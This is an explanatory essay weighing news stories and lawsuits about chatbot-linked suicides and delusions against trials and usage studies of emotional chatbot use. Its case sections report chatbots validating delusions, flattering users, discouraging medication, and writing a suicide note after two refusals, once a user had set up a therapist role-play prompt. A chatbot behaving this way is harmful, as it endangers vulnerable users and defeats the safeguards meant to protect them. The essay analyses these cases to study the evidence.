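# Emotional Chatbot Use: Comparing News Stories with Systematic Evidence

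## Emotional chatbot use and why the evidence seems to conflict

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most people who use one want help with work, study or practical questions. Some also use it emotionally, meaning they talk to it for comfort, personal advice, companionship or romance. For example, they may tell it about a divorce, ask it whether to forgive a friend, talk to it at night because nobody else is awake, or treat it as a partner.

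Two bodies of evidence about emotional chatbot use seem to contradict each other. Journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers have linked chatbots to suicides and delusions, and journalists have also interviewed people who believe a chatbot comforted them or even kept them alive. These accounts alone would suggest that chatbots have powerful effects, good or bad. Researchers who work with usage logs, surveys and experiments mostly report that emotional conversations are a small share of the total, and that after some weeks the average participant is about as well off as she would have been anyway. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, found no sign of emotional engagement in the vast majority of conversations analysed.

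The individual cases and the study averages could both be accurate, because they may be evidence about different things. Neither should be thrown out, whether the cases as anecdotes or the averages as statistics that happen to suit the companies. One well-documented death is evidence about whether a chatbot can contribute to a death, but not about how often that happens. Averages help researchers judge whether use is beneficial on balance, at least for people like those studied, though they are a poor guide to what happens to one user in a hundred thousand.

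### What people use, and how many use it

Researchers define emotional use in different ways. OpenAI prefers the term "affective use", and its automated classifiers searched conversations for cues of empathy, affection or support. These cues do not always match the user's purpose. A woman who asks in businesslike prose whether to leave her husband is making emotional use of a chatbot but may leave few of them, while a programmer who tells a chatbot he loves it for finding a bug leaves one without wanting comfort. Emotional reliance is narrower than either emotional purpose or emotional tone. It means attachment to a chatbot that comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Someone can talk to a chatbot about a bereavement every evening for a month without becoming reliant in this sense.

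The products differ too. Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for any task. They sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, as a friend, partner or fictional character. Therapy chatbots are designed to provide psychological support, and their developers usually test them for that purpose. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises one such test, in which the symptoms of adults with a therapy chatbot improved more than those of adults on a waiting list. This result is encouraging for therapy chatbots, but it is weak evidence about companion or general-purpose chatbots.

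These labels describe what a company sells, but customers may use the product differently. OpenAI acknowledges that people may use ChatGPT to replace or mimic human relationships, although it did not design it for that. So some emotional use takes place on widely used products that were not built for it. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If one in a hundred of them used it emotionally, that would be 12 million people.

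A figure like this provides a denominator, the number of people or conversations among which a counted event could have occurred. Twenty deaths among 20,000 users would be a catastrophe, while twenty among 200 million might be fewer than expected by chance. The result also depends on whether the denominator is people or conversations. If every user had a hundred conversations a month and one of them was about loneliness, emotional use would make up one percent of conversations but involve every user.

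The user counts used as denominators are also less reliable than they look. Radar Digital points out that OpenAI's researchers, in a 2025 paper, described counting login credentials and, for visitors without a login, browser cookies. A person who visits from a phone and a laptop without logging in may count twice. Calculating the rate of harm from emotional use requires the number of people who use a chatbot emotionally, which login counts don't measure.

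### What it takes to measure an effect

Suppose a student feels less lonely after two weeks of chatting with a companion chatbot. She might have felt less lonely anyway, because the term had gone on and she had met people. The effect of the chatbot is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot or with a different one. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for a single person, including someone who credits a chatbot with saving her life or someone whose family blames a chatbot for his death.

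Researchers therefore compare groups, and their results depend heavily on which groups they choose. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 300 first-semester university students. Those who texted with another student they didn't know became less lonely. Talking to a companion chatbot worked less well than that, and had no detectable benefit over writing one sentence a day in a journal. A chatbot is more likely to look helpful when it is compared with a waiting list, because people on the list get nothing while they wait.

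Without a suitable comparison group, even a large study can leave the direction of causation unclear. El Español's *Los 'chatbots' de IA que prometen combatir la soledad pueden acabar agravándola* (2026) reports on a Stanford study of more than 1,100 Character.AI users, in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from the chatbots had lower wellbeing. The chatbots may have made these users unhappier, or unhappy people with few friends may be more likely to seek support from chatbots, or both.

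A randomized trial deals with this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck and by treatment. A researcher might toss a coin for each of 1,000 volunteers and give a chatbot to those who get heads. The tails group then serves as an estimate of how the heads group would have fared without the chatbot. But a trial can test only the comparison that researchers set up. In the MIT Media Lab's trial, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, some by text and some by voice, some on personal topics and some on impersonal ones. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can show whether one way of using it is better than another, but not whether participants would have been better off without it.

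A trial normally estimates an average effect, the mean difference that chatbot use makes to an outcome across a defined group. If the chatbot group finishes with a mean wellbeing score of 62 and the comparison group with 61, the average effect is one point. That average describes only the group studied. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, for example, both excluded people who gave their age as under 18, so their averages are for adults.

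A one-point change can be large or small depending on the scale, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores typically vary between people. If wellbeing scores have an SD of 20 points, a one-point gain is 0.05 SD, which is far smaller than the usual differences between people.

Chance also affects any result, because a different random assignment would have produced slightly different groups. A confidence interval, usually set at the 95% level, gives the range of effect sizes compatible with a study's data. With 500 people in each group and an SD of 20 points, a measured effect of exactly zero has an interval of roughly −2.5 to +2.5 points, or about 0.12 SD either way. A finding of "no effect" from such a trial means that the average effect is probably smaller than that. Across a hundred million people, an effect well inside the interval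 could still matter a good deal.

### How an average of zero can hide serious harm

An invented example illustrates the main difficulty. It has three populations of 1,000 chatbot users each and a wellbeing scale with a standard deviation of 20 points. In this example we also know the chatbot's effect on every user, which would be impossible in practice.

| Invented population | Effect on each person | Average effect |
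|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody changes | 0 |
| B | 980 people gain 1 point; 20 people lose 49 points | 0 |
| C | 500 people gain 5 points; 500 people lose 5 points | 0 |

In population B, the small gains and the large losses each total 980 points, so the average change is zero. Nearly everyone is slightly better off, but twenty people have dropped by about two and a half SDs, which on most scales is enough to take someone from an ordinary life to a desperate one. A researcher who knew only the average could not tell B from A, where the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

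She might also struggle to tell the two populations apart by the spread of their scores. Scores in population B should be more spread out, since a few people have fallen a long way. But if the harm affects people regardless of how they started, the SD rises only from 20 points to about 21, and a trial with 500 people in each group could easily miss that change. Looking for individuals who got dramatically worse wouldn't help much either, because some people in the comparison group will also have had a terrible month, and an individual score doesn't show what caused it.

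Population B's two percent is too high a rate to represent the severe harms in the news. Rare severe harm means death, a suicide attempt, psychosis or psychiatric admission, affecting too few users to noticeably change an average. If a chatbot caused such harm to one in 100,000 emotional users, and each of them lost 49 points, the average would fall by about 0.0005 points, which no study could detect. A trial that gave the chatbot to 500 people would have about a one in 200 chance of including anyone harmed this way, and a participant who died would be missing from the final questionnaire. At the same rate, 1,000 out of 100 million emotional users would be harmed, enough for two or three news stories a day for a year.

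Rare benefits would be just as hard to see in an average. If a chatbot talked one user in 100,000 out of suicide, the average would not noticeably change, but newspapers could still publish many sincere accounts of rescue.

OpenAI's researchers found a similar problem in their own data. Strongly emotional use was concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, and they warned that platform-wide averages might not reveal its impact.

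The example shows that chatbots could cause a series of real tragedies even if their average effect is zero, but it doesn't establish that they harm anyone. A zero average is equally compatible with population A, in which the tragedies would have happened without the chatbot. Telling these possibilities apart requires other kinds of evidence.

### Four questions to keep apart

Much of the public argument about emotional use goes wrong when an answer to one question passes for an answer to another. There are four of them:

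1. How common is emotional use?
2. What does it do to people on average?
3. How often does it do severe harm?
4. What does the total come to, across everyone who uses chatbots this way?

The first question requires a definition of emotional use and a total to measure it against, but no estimate of what would have happened without the chatbot. Its answer doesn't show whether the use helps or harms people. The second requires a comparison group, ideally one formed by random assignment. The third is harder than it looks because it requires a count of events, a count of the people at risk, and a judgement about which events would have happened without the chatbot. A reported case, meaning one identifiable person whose experience a journalist or lawsuit describes, can help with that judgement but not with the count of people at risk.

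The right remedy depends on who is harmed. If the average effect were slightly negative, chatbots would have to change how they talk to everybody. If the average were fine and the harm fell on a few people in crisis, it would make more sense to recognise those people and respond to them well, because a general restriction might take a small comfort away from millions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. A policymaker who confuses the average effect with the harm to a few people risks both errors.

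Multiplying the average effect by the number of users can't fully answer the fourth question, because the average leaves out some people and outcomes. It comes from volunteers who were well enough to take part and who answered the last questionnaire, so rare severe harms, and any rare rescues, have to be counted separately. They are also measured in different units. A trial measures changes in loneliness in fractions of an SD, while a coroner's file records a death, and no statistical method can determine how many small reductions in loneliness would make up for a death. Someone has to make that judgment, and people who agree on all the facts may still decide differently.

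## What the reported tragedies and rescues document

Counting severe harms or rescues requires first finding out what happened to particular people. Chat logs make this easier. Nobody could ever reconstruct what a troubled teenager took from a song or a television programme, but a log contains every message between the user and the chatbot. However, the public rarely sees a complete log. In a lawsuit, the family's lawyers quote the most damaging passages, while the company's lawyers quote the most responsible ones.

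### Two teenagers and the lawsuits over their deaths

Sewell Setzer III was a 14-year-old in Florida who used Character.AI, where people talk to characters created mostly by other users. After he died by suicide, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her allegation that he died as a result of extensive and deeply intimate conversations with the chatbots. Her complaint quoted some of these conversations, including romantic exchanges with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The excerpts are good evidence that a companion chatbot sent romantic messages to a child, but weaker evidence about why he died, because they cover only what happened in the app.

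Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's free speech protections barred the claims, but Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group on Garcia's side, she also accepted that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google knew of the dangers and gave Character.AI significant help. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The ruling was therefore a victory for Garcia, but not a finding that the chatbot caused her son's death. The court also treated the chatbot as a product, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes, whereas OpenAI prefers to call ChatGPT a service. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

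The parties in the Setzer case settled, so no jury will weigh the evidence. Harrison Dupré dates the settlement to 2025, although KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* still described Character.AI and Google as settling wrongful-death suits in 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and has since found a buyer for its platform, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. The company promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to the buyer. This protects the children's privacy, but the company did not explain what would happen to those records, which are the best evidence available about how its chatbots treated minors.

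Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who used ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to end his life. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market for money (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the full chat history showed ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that he also told the chatbot he had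 repeatedly reached out to people in his life, including ones he trusted.

Both sides could be right about what is in the log, since a chatbot can refer someone to help a hundred times and still give him dangerous replies in between. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of his messages concerned suicide, because a hundred referrals in 150 such messages would be very different from a hundred in 5,000. OpenAI treats the number as evidence that the safeguard worked, but it could equally be evidence that the safeguard failed, since it implies that the software responded to signs of danger on a hundred occasions and that the conversation carried on after most of them.

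The company's point about his earlier suicidal thoughts is stronger, because it suggests that he might have died anyway, but it does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed. People who are already at risk are also the most likely to be hurt by a bad reply. KFF Health News quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as conceding something similar in general terms, that people in "fragile psychiatric situations" could get into a worse one while using a model like GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in 2024.

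The Raines' case is now one of a large group. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits be coordinated so the parties can share evidence and resolve common legal issues together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The court was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits from October that will probably join the group, along with separate suits by eight state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. As of early December 2026, the Raines appear to have neither a verdict nor a trial date.

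### An 1,800-page log

Sophie Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue OpenAI after her death. Instead, her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave reporters the whole chat log, so outsiders have been able to read far more of it than a legal complaint would normally quote.

Rottenberg was 29 and had recently left a job in public health policy. In the autumn of 2024, anxious and sleeping poorly, she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. She died by suicide the following February. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know how much danger she was in. Months later the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT.

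Rottenberg mostly asked ChatGPT for mundane things, such as recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy. But she had also given it a prompt, popular on Reddit, that made it play a therapist called Harry, and she told Harry what she was hiding from everyone else. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and produced a six-step plan that included seeing a therapist, drawing up a safety plan and contacting the 988 crisis line. It also responded to her questions about psychiatric drugs as if it were a qualified professional. When she asked it to write her suicide note, it refused twice, but the third time it wrote the note that she left for her parents.

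NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a non-profit organisation for people with suicidal thoughts. She thought ChatGPT responded to Rottenberg's requests but overlooked her state of mind. A therapist, in her view, would first have asked when the suicidal thoughts came and what had happened just before. Whiteside also thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to confide in her own therapist. An independent expert's reading of the log is better evidence than excerpts chosen by either side's lawyers. But Whiteside knew when she read it that Rottenberg had died, and hindsight makes almost any such conversation seem full of missed chances.

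Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have shown in her relationships with real people, and that "she might be alive today". The log partly supports this, because it shows that Rottenberg could put her despair into words. It is harder to know whether she would have said those words to a person. Reiley and Whiteside both think that she was deeply ashamed, and she may have confided in the chatbot because it was not a person. People were hiding suicidal plans from their therapists long before chatbots existed.

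OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and told NPR that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts. In May 2026 it added an optional feature that can alert someone the user has chosen if a conversation raises serious concern. This at least addresses the problem Reiley describes, but users have to set it up, and Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that they can get around it by opening another account.

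### Delusions in a lawsuit and in a clinic

Some of the people who have sued OpenAI are survivors. One is Allan Brooks, aged 48, who alleges that ChatGPT caused him emotional and psychological harm. Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT’s Dark Side Encouraged Wave of Suicides, Grieving Families Say* describes Brooks's suit and six others from November 2025. OpenAI responded to the seven suits by saying that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. Brooks's case is now in the same coordinated proceeding as the Raines', according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026).

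A newer lawsuit contains an unusually specific account of how a delusion grew. *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus* (Prada, 2026) reports that a Californian man sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his religious delusions during a manic episode before he attempted suicide. The details below are his side of the story and come from *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Ars Technica article.

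The 34-year-old man had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly to read about strength training, nutrition and the stock market. In 2024 he was diagnosed with bipolar I disorder, which causes episodes of mania, and that autumn he began to tell the chatbot about his diagnosis and medication. The following February, during a manic episode, he argued with the crew of an aeroplane, who had him removed. ChatGPT described the incident as a spiritual experience and a calling. When he wrote that he was afraid he was delusional, it kept building on this spiritual explanation. He came to believe that he was Jesus. In some conversations ChatGPT advised him to get professional help, while in others it confirmed the belief. Later he decided that ChatGPT itself was Jesus or God and would appear to him in person, and it assured him that this would happen soon. When nobody came, he used ChatGPT almost constantly,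 lost sleep and attempted suicide. An emergency crew found him in time, and he spent almost two weeks in hospital.

Because he already had bipolar disorder, and mania often involves religious delusions, he would struggle to prove that ChatGPT caused the episode. He may have a stronger case that ChatGPT prolonged or worsened it. A clean medical history would not settle the question either. Joe Ceccanti's widow, who brought another of the November suits, says he had no psychotic illness before he became delusional and later died. That makes an outside trigger more plausible, but his delusions could also have been the first episode of an illness that would have developed anyway.

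News stories rarely include the results of a medical examination. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), a case report from a London health service, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department. She was talking fast and hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians, and she believed that she had special importance and that other people could hear her thoughts. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and, when she asked about past lives, suggested that she had supernatural powers.

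A newspaper could accurately report that a chatbot encouraged a lonely girl to think she had supernatural powers and that she became psychotic. The clinical record adds a good deal to this:

- For a week she had had cold symptoms and had not slept at all. She had a mild fever and a fast pulse, and was probably suffering from a viral infection.
- She had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.
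- Doctors admitted her to a children's ward and tested extensively for a physical disease that might explain her confusion. They found none.
- She had a history of anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts, and relatives with mood disorders. Other children had bullied her, and she was under pressure at school.
- Her mania cleared over three weeks of intensive treatment at home. About two months after she first came to hospital she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

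The tests make one rival explanation less likely, but the family history and the later diagnosis make another more likely. The diagnosis matters most because it suggests that she might well have become ill at some point without any chatbot. A reporter who followed the story only as far as the hospital would have missed the diagnosis.

The chatbot may still have contributed to the girl's illness, though. She recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to it, "like a replacement friend". Loss of sleep can trigger mania, and mania also reduces the need for sleep, so the late conversations could have been a cause of her illness, an early symptom, or both. Aquilina concludes that such tools may help to bring on or prolong serious mental illness in combination with other risk factors, and the evidence does not seem to support a stronger conclusion.

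*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews other clinical reports with similar complications. In one, a 26-year-old woman came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative after about two sleepless nights of intensive conversation with a chatbot, which told her "you're not crazy". She had also been taking stimulants. She recovered with antipsychotic medication, came off it, continued to use the chatbot and relapsed. When doctors suspect that a drug caused a patient's symptoms, a relapse on renewed exposure is one of the better signs a single case can provide. Her relapse is ambiguous evidence against the chatbot, because stopping the medication could have caused it by itself.

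### People who say a chatbot helped them

Vince Lahey of Carefree, Arizona, told KFF Health News that chatbots gave him "someone that I could share more secrets with than my therapist". He likes their feedback and support, and he finds it easier to open up to them because he does not care what they think of him. He embraces them even though they sometimes berate him or lead him into fights with his ex-wife.

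Lahey and Rottenberg each had a human therapist and told a chatbot things that the therapist did not hear. This looks like a benefit in his case and a danger in hers, mainly because we know how each of them was doing afterwards. If Rottenberg had recovered, the same log could have supported a grateful article about the chatbot that encouraged her to see a therapist and gave her a crisis line number.

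A chatbot might plausibly help someone like Lahey because it is available at night, costs little or nothing and does not gossip. It can also imitate some of what therapists do. Preston Roche, a psychiatry resident, was impressed at first when ChatGPT used a standard technique from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients put their negative thoughts "on trial". He changed his mind about chatbots as therapists after reading online accounts of users who became psychotic or were encouraged to make harmful decisions. Both opinions could be correct, since he based the first on his own conversation and the second largely on other people's.

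In January 2025 Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times a married woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. Someone in that position is the best judge of whether she feels loved, and there is no reason to treat her account as confused or dishonest, but she can't judge with the same authority whether the romance makes her life better overall. That depends on what she would otherwise have done with the time and affection, including whether she would have given any of it to her husband.

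The most striking claims are about survival. In one survey, some students who used Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. To check such a claim properly, we would need a complete chat log and the recollections of people who saw the person at the time, as we have for Rottenberg. These are seldom public, because someone who has recovered has little reason to give a reporter 1,800 pages of private conversation, and no court will order a company to disclose them.

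Suppose we did have such a log. In it, a man writes that he intends to kill himself, the chatbot urges him to call his brother, and he does. The log would be strong evidence that the chatbot prompted the call, but much weaker evidence that he would otherwise have died, because most suicidal crises pass and most people who consider suicide never attempt it. This is no reason to doubt his gratitude or to wish the chatbot had replied differently.

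### What one log can prove

An authentic log proves that a system produced certain replies. If a company claims that its chatbot refuses to write suicide notes, one log of it writing one is enough to refute the claim. According to KFF Health News, OpenAI has alleged in one case that the user misused ChatGPT by inducing it to discuss suicide. How much a user steered the conversation may matter for blame, but it matters less for judging the safeguard, which is meant to work even when someone in distress tries to get around it.

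Logs also show that safeguards can fail in long conversations, including in ways that a short test would miss. Rottenberg got her note on the third request, so a tester who tried only once or twice would have seen no failure. The family of Zane Shamblin, 23, allege that in his last conversation with ChatGPT, which lasted more than four hours, it recommended a crisis line only once and otherwise glorified suicide. Abesadze and colleagues also summarise a study of 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from people who had fallen into delusions. The researchers found persistent flattery, and inconsistent responses to users' suicidal or violent thoughts.

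Third, a case can make a mechanism plausible. Abesadze and colleagues hypothesize a "delusional feedback loop", in which a vulnerable person tells a chatbot about a distorted belief, the chatbot validates it, and the person returns with a stronger version. The Californian's account fits this closely, as do many others, but that is weak support because the hypothesis came from cases of this kind. Abesadze and colleagues also accept in their review that causality remains unclear.

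One patient in the review was a 19-year-old whose psychosis seemed not to respond to antipsychotic tablets. He spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him not to take the tablets. If the tablets were failing because he wasn't taking them, a long-acting injection should work, and he did improve after he switched to one. His doctors also helped him change how he used the chatbot and rebuild his contact with people, so the injection may not explain all of his improvement. Still, the case links the chatbot's replies to his illness through a fairly specific chain of events, which the switch to an injection partly tested.

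The causal chain is even clearer in a case that didn't involve emotional use. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history became paranoid and started to hallucinate after he acted on misinformation from a chatbot and replaced table salt with sodium bromide. Bromide poisoning is rare and distinctive, so there are few other explanations for his symptoms. Despair is harder to attribute to a chatbot because it has many possible causes and leaves no chemical trace.

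### Why neither a death nor a rescue reveals its counterfactual

Nobody can observe what would have happened to Raine, Rottenberg or Lahey without a chatbot. In an invented example, 100 people are in the same kind of crisis, and 10 would die without a chatbot while 15 die with one. If the chatbot saved nobody, it caused 5 of the 15 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular family's loss is one in three. But if it also saved 5 people who would otherwise have died, it must have caused 10 of the 15 deaths, and the chance rises to two in three. The 85 survivors would then include the 5 it saved and 80 who would have lived anyway, and all 85 might be equally grateful. So even someone who knew both death rates exactly could not tell a bereaved mother or a grateful survivor what the chatbot did in their case.

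The example treats 100 people as interchangeable, but a detailed log lets us tell them apart. Suppose one user writes that she is about to wake her parents, the chatbot talks her out of it, and she dies that night. Another user, who has already decided to end her life, uses the chatbot only to edit her CV and also dies. It would be unreasonable to give both deaths the same one-in-three chance. Juries and coroners regularly make judgements like this without needing certainty. An American civil court generally asks whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed substantially to the harm, even if other causes contributed too.

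The reply is stronger when we compare the chatbot with one that answered differently than when we compare it with no chatbot. When the Californian wrote that he was afraid he was delusional, he still had some insight into his condition, and a response that took the fear seriously and urged him to call his doctor might well have helped. To judge whether he would have been safer with no chatbot, we would need to know whom he would have talked to instead and whether his mania would have led to the same outcome anyway, and the log contains almost nothing about either.

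A lawsuit that blames a death on defective design can rest largely on a comparison with what would have happened with a better chatbot. Someone who cites the same death to argue that people should not confide in chatbots at all relies on a comparison with what would have happened with no chatbot, for which the evidence is thinner. Defenders of chatbots who cite rescues rely on that thinner evidence too.

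Even for the narrower question, a chat log omits whatever the person did not type. NPR could establish that ChatGPT recommended the 988 line to Rottenberg, but not whether she contacted it. Phone records, medical notes and interviews with friends can fill some of these gaps, so a trial or an inquest can reach a better-founded judgement about one death than a newspaper reader who has seen ten quoted messages.

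## How cases reach the news and what that hides

Newspaper readers see only the cases that reached a newspaper. Before a death becomes a story, someone has to find the conversation, connect it to the death, and be willing to talk about it or sue. Then an editor has to decide the story is worth running. Most cases drop out along the way, and some are more likely to drop out than others. The resulting distortion in what readers see is called a selection effect.

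### From an outcome to an article

Relatives often don't think to check chatbot conversations. In The Verge's *How chatbots — and their makers — are enabling AI psychosis* (2025), the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill recalls that Adam Raine's father wanted to get into his son's phone because he expected to find something in the text messages or social media apps. He opened ChatGPT and found his son's conversations. If he had checked only the texts, the death would probably have looked like a suicide unrelated to a chatbot.

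News stories that depend on someone finding a chat log are more likely to involve deaths, because few people search a relative's phone after a difficult year. They are also more likely to involve apps that save conversations and users who don't delete them. Minors are probably over-represented too, since parents can often unlock a child's phone, whereas an adult who lived alone may leave a laptop that nobody can open.

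For the case to reach the news, whoever finds the log must then decide that it mattered. Almost any parent will see a hundred pages about suicide as an explanation for what happened, but few will see one in a hundred pages about homework, even if those conversations kept a lonely boy awake until three every night.

Many families would rather grieve in private. A lawsuit gives them a reason to speak publicly, but they need a lawyer who will take the case. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the damages, so they have good reason to prefer cases with a death, a chat transcript and a defendant with money. They have less reason to represent someone whose marriage slowly failed while he talked to an obscure app.

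Editors normally do not cover suicides. Many newsrooms do not report the individual suicides of people who are not well known, according to RTDNA's *Reporting on Suicide*, a guide for broadcast and digital journalists. The literature review *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* cites a finding that only about 1 percent of Australian suicides reached the media. The figure varies widely by place, and was 39 percent in an Indian survey, *Coverage of suicide deaths in newspapers and perceptions of suicide loss survivors*.

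Youth can make a death more newsworthy. Davico, Arletti and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide in the press*, searched Italy's three largest newspapers over seven months. Minors account for less than 2 percent of suicides but made up 11.5 percent of the cases in these papers, and each adolescent case received an average of 3.2 articles, compared with 1.6 for each adult case. This may not hold everywhere, since the Australian research found that the media under-reported suicides by young people.

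A death is also more likely to reach the news if there is something to blame. *The Number and Characteristics of Newspaper and Twitter Reports on Suicides* (2018) compares coverage of suicides and road deaths among people aged 11 to 18. Newspapers were less likely to report a recent suicide than a recent road death, but they found suicides related to bullying especially newsworthy. A story can blame a chatbot as it would a bully, and if the chatbot is well known, many readers will have it on their own phones.

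### Lawsuits and tips

A lawsuit removes several of these obstacles. By the time a family sues, it has already found the log and decided to speak, and the complaint gives a reporter a narrative, named people and quotable messages. Advocacy groups make the reporter's work even easier. When Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits against OpenAI in October, its press release linked to the complaints and included a moving statement from a bereaved father. The group counts raising public awareness among the achievements of its earlier cases.

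One lawsuit can produce several articles. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* and *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) apparently cover the same suit. Someone who saw all three headlines could easily mistake them for reports of three different deaths.

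The number of lawsuits doesn't show how many individual cases of alleged harm there are. Bernard and Hendrix list 13 complaints against OpenAI from two days in October 2026, but only four concerned individuals whom its products had allegedly harmed. Eight came from state attorneys general who used the same outside counsel and repeated long passages word for word, and the last was a class action about children's data.

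The Daily Journal reported 13 lawsuits against OpenAI when a San Francisco judge ordered them coordinated in January. By December the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some of that growth may reflect new harm, but some must reflect delay, because families need time to find chat logs and a lawyer. The Lebanese family waited three months without hearing what investigators had found on their son's devices, and sued about six months after his death.

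Reporters also find cases without lawyers' help, often because one story brings in the next. Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* describes how this happened at the Wall Street Journal. After the newspaper profiled a man treated for psychosis, a reader's tip led its reporters to a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and coverage of that case brought a tip about a death involving Google's Gemini. For another project, Online Journalism Awards' *The Chatbot Delusions*, two Bloomberg Businessweek reporters sought out people affected by such delusions and interviewed nearly twenty. This is a sensible way to investigate a danger, but it can't show how common the danger is, because the reporters were looking for people who had been harmed.

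Hill's cases came from emails she began receiving in March 2025. The senders believed they had made a great discovery with ChatGPT and wrote that the chatbot had told them to contact her. According to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*, ChatGPT had recommended her as "empathetic" and "grounded". In these cases, then, ChatGPT helped select which of its users a reporter heard from.

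### A review of 71 articles

The most systematic evidence on this coverage comes from *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review by Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) in *JMIR Mental Health*. They searched Google News for articles in English or French published since November 2022, combining terms for chatbots with words such as "psychosis", "suicide" and "hospitalization", and screened the first 100 results for each query. Of the 214 articles they found, 71 met their criteria, and these described 36 different cases. Two coders then read every article and recorded its features.

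| Feature of the article | Articles with the feature | Articles counted |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome was a death by suicide | 35 | 61 |
| The outcome was admission to a psychiatric hospital | 12 | 61 |
| The evidence was mainly chat logs or screenshots | 34 | 61 |
| The evidence was mainly police or medical records | 1 | 61 |
| The article mentioned a lawsuit | 42 | 45 |
| The article included calls for regulation | 51 | 60 |
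| The article noted an alternative explanation | 4 | 71 |
| The product was ChatGPT | 51 | 71 |

The counts for medical records and alternative explanations are the most worrying. In the London case described earlier, the girl's family history and later diagnosis changed the meaning of her chat log, and almost none of these articles gave readers that kind of information. More than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness. The reporters chose their verbs more carefully. The main causal term was "alleged" in 33 of 61 articles and "caused" in only 5.

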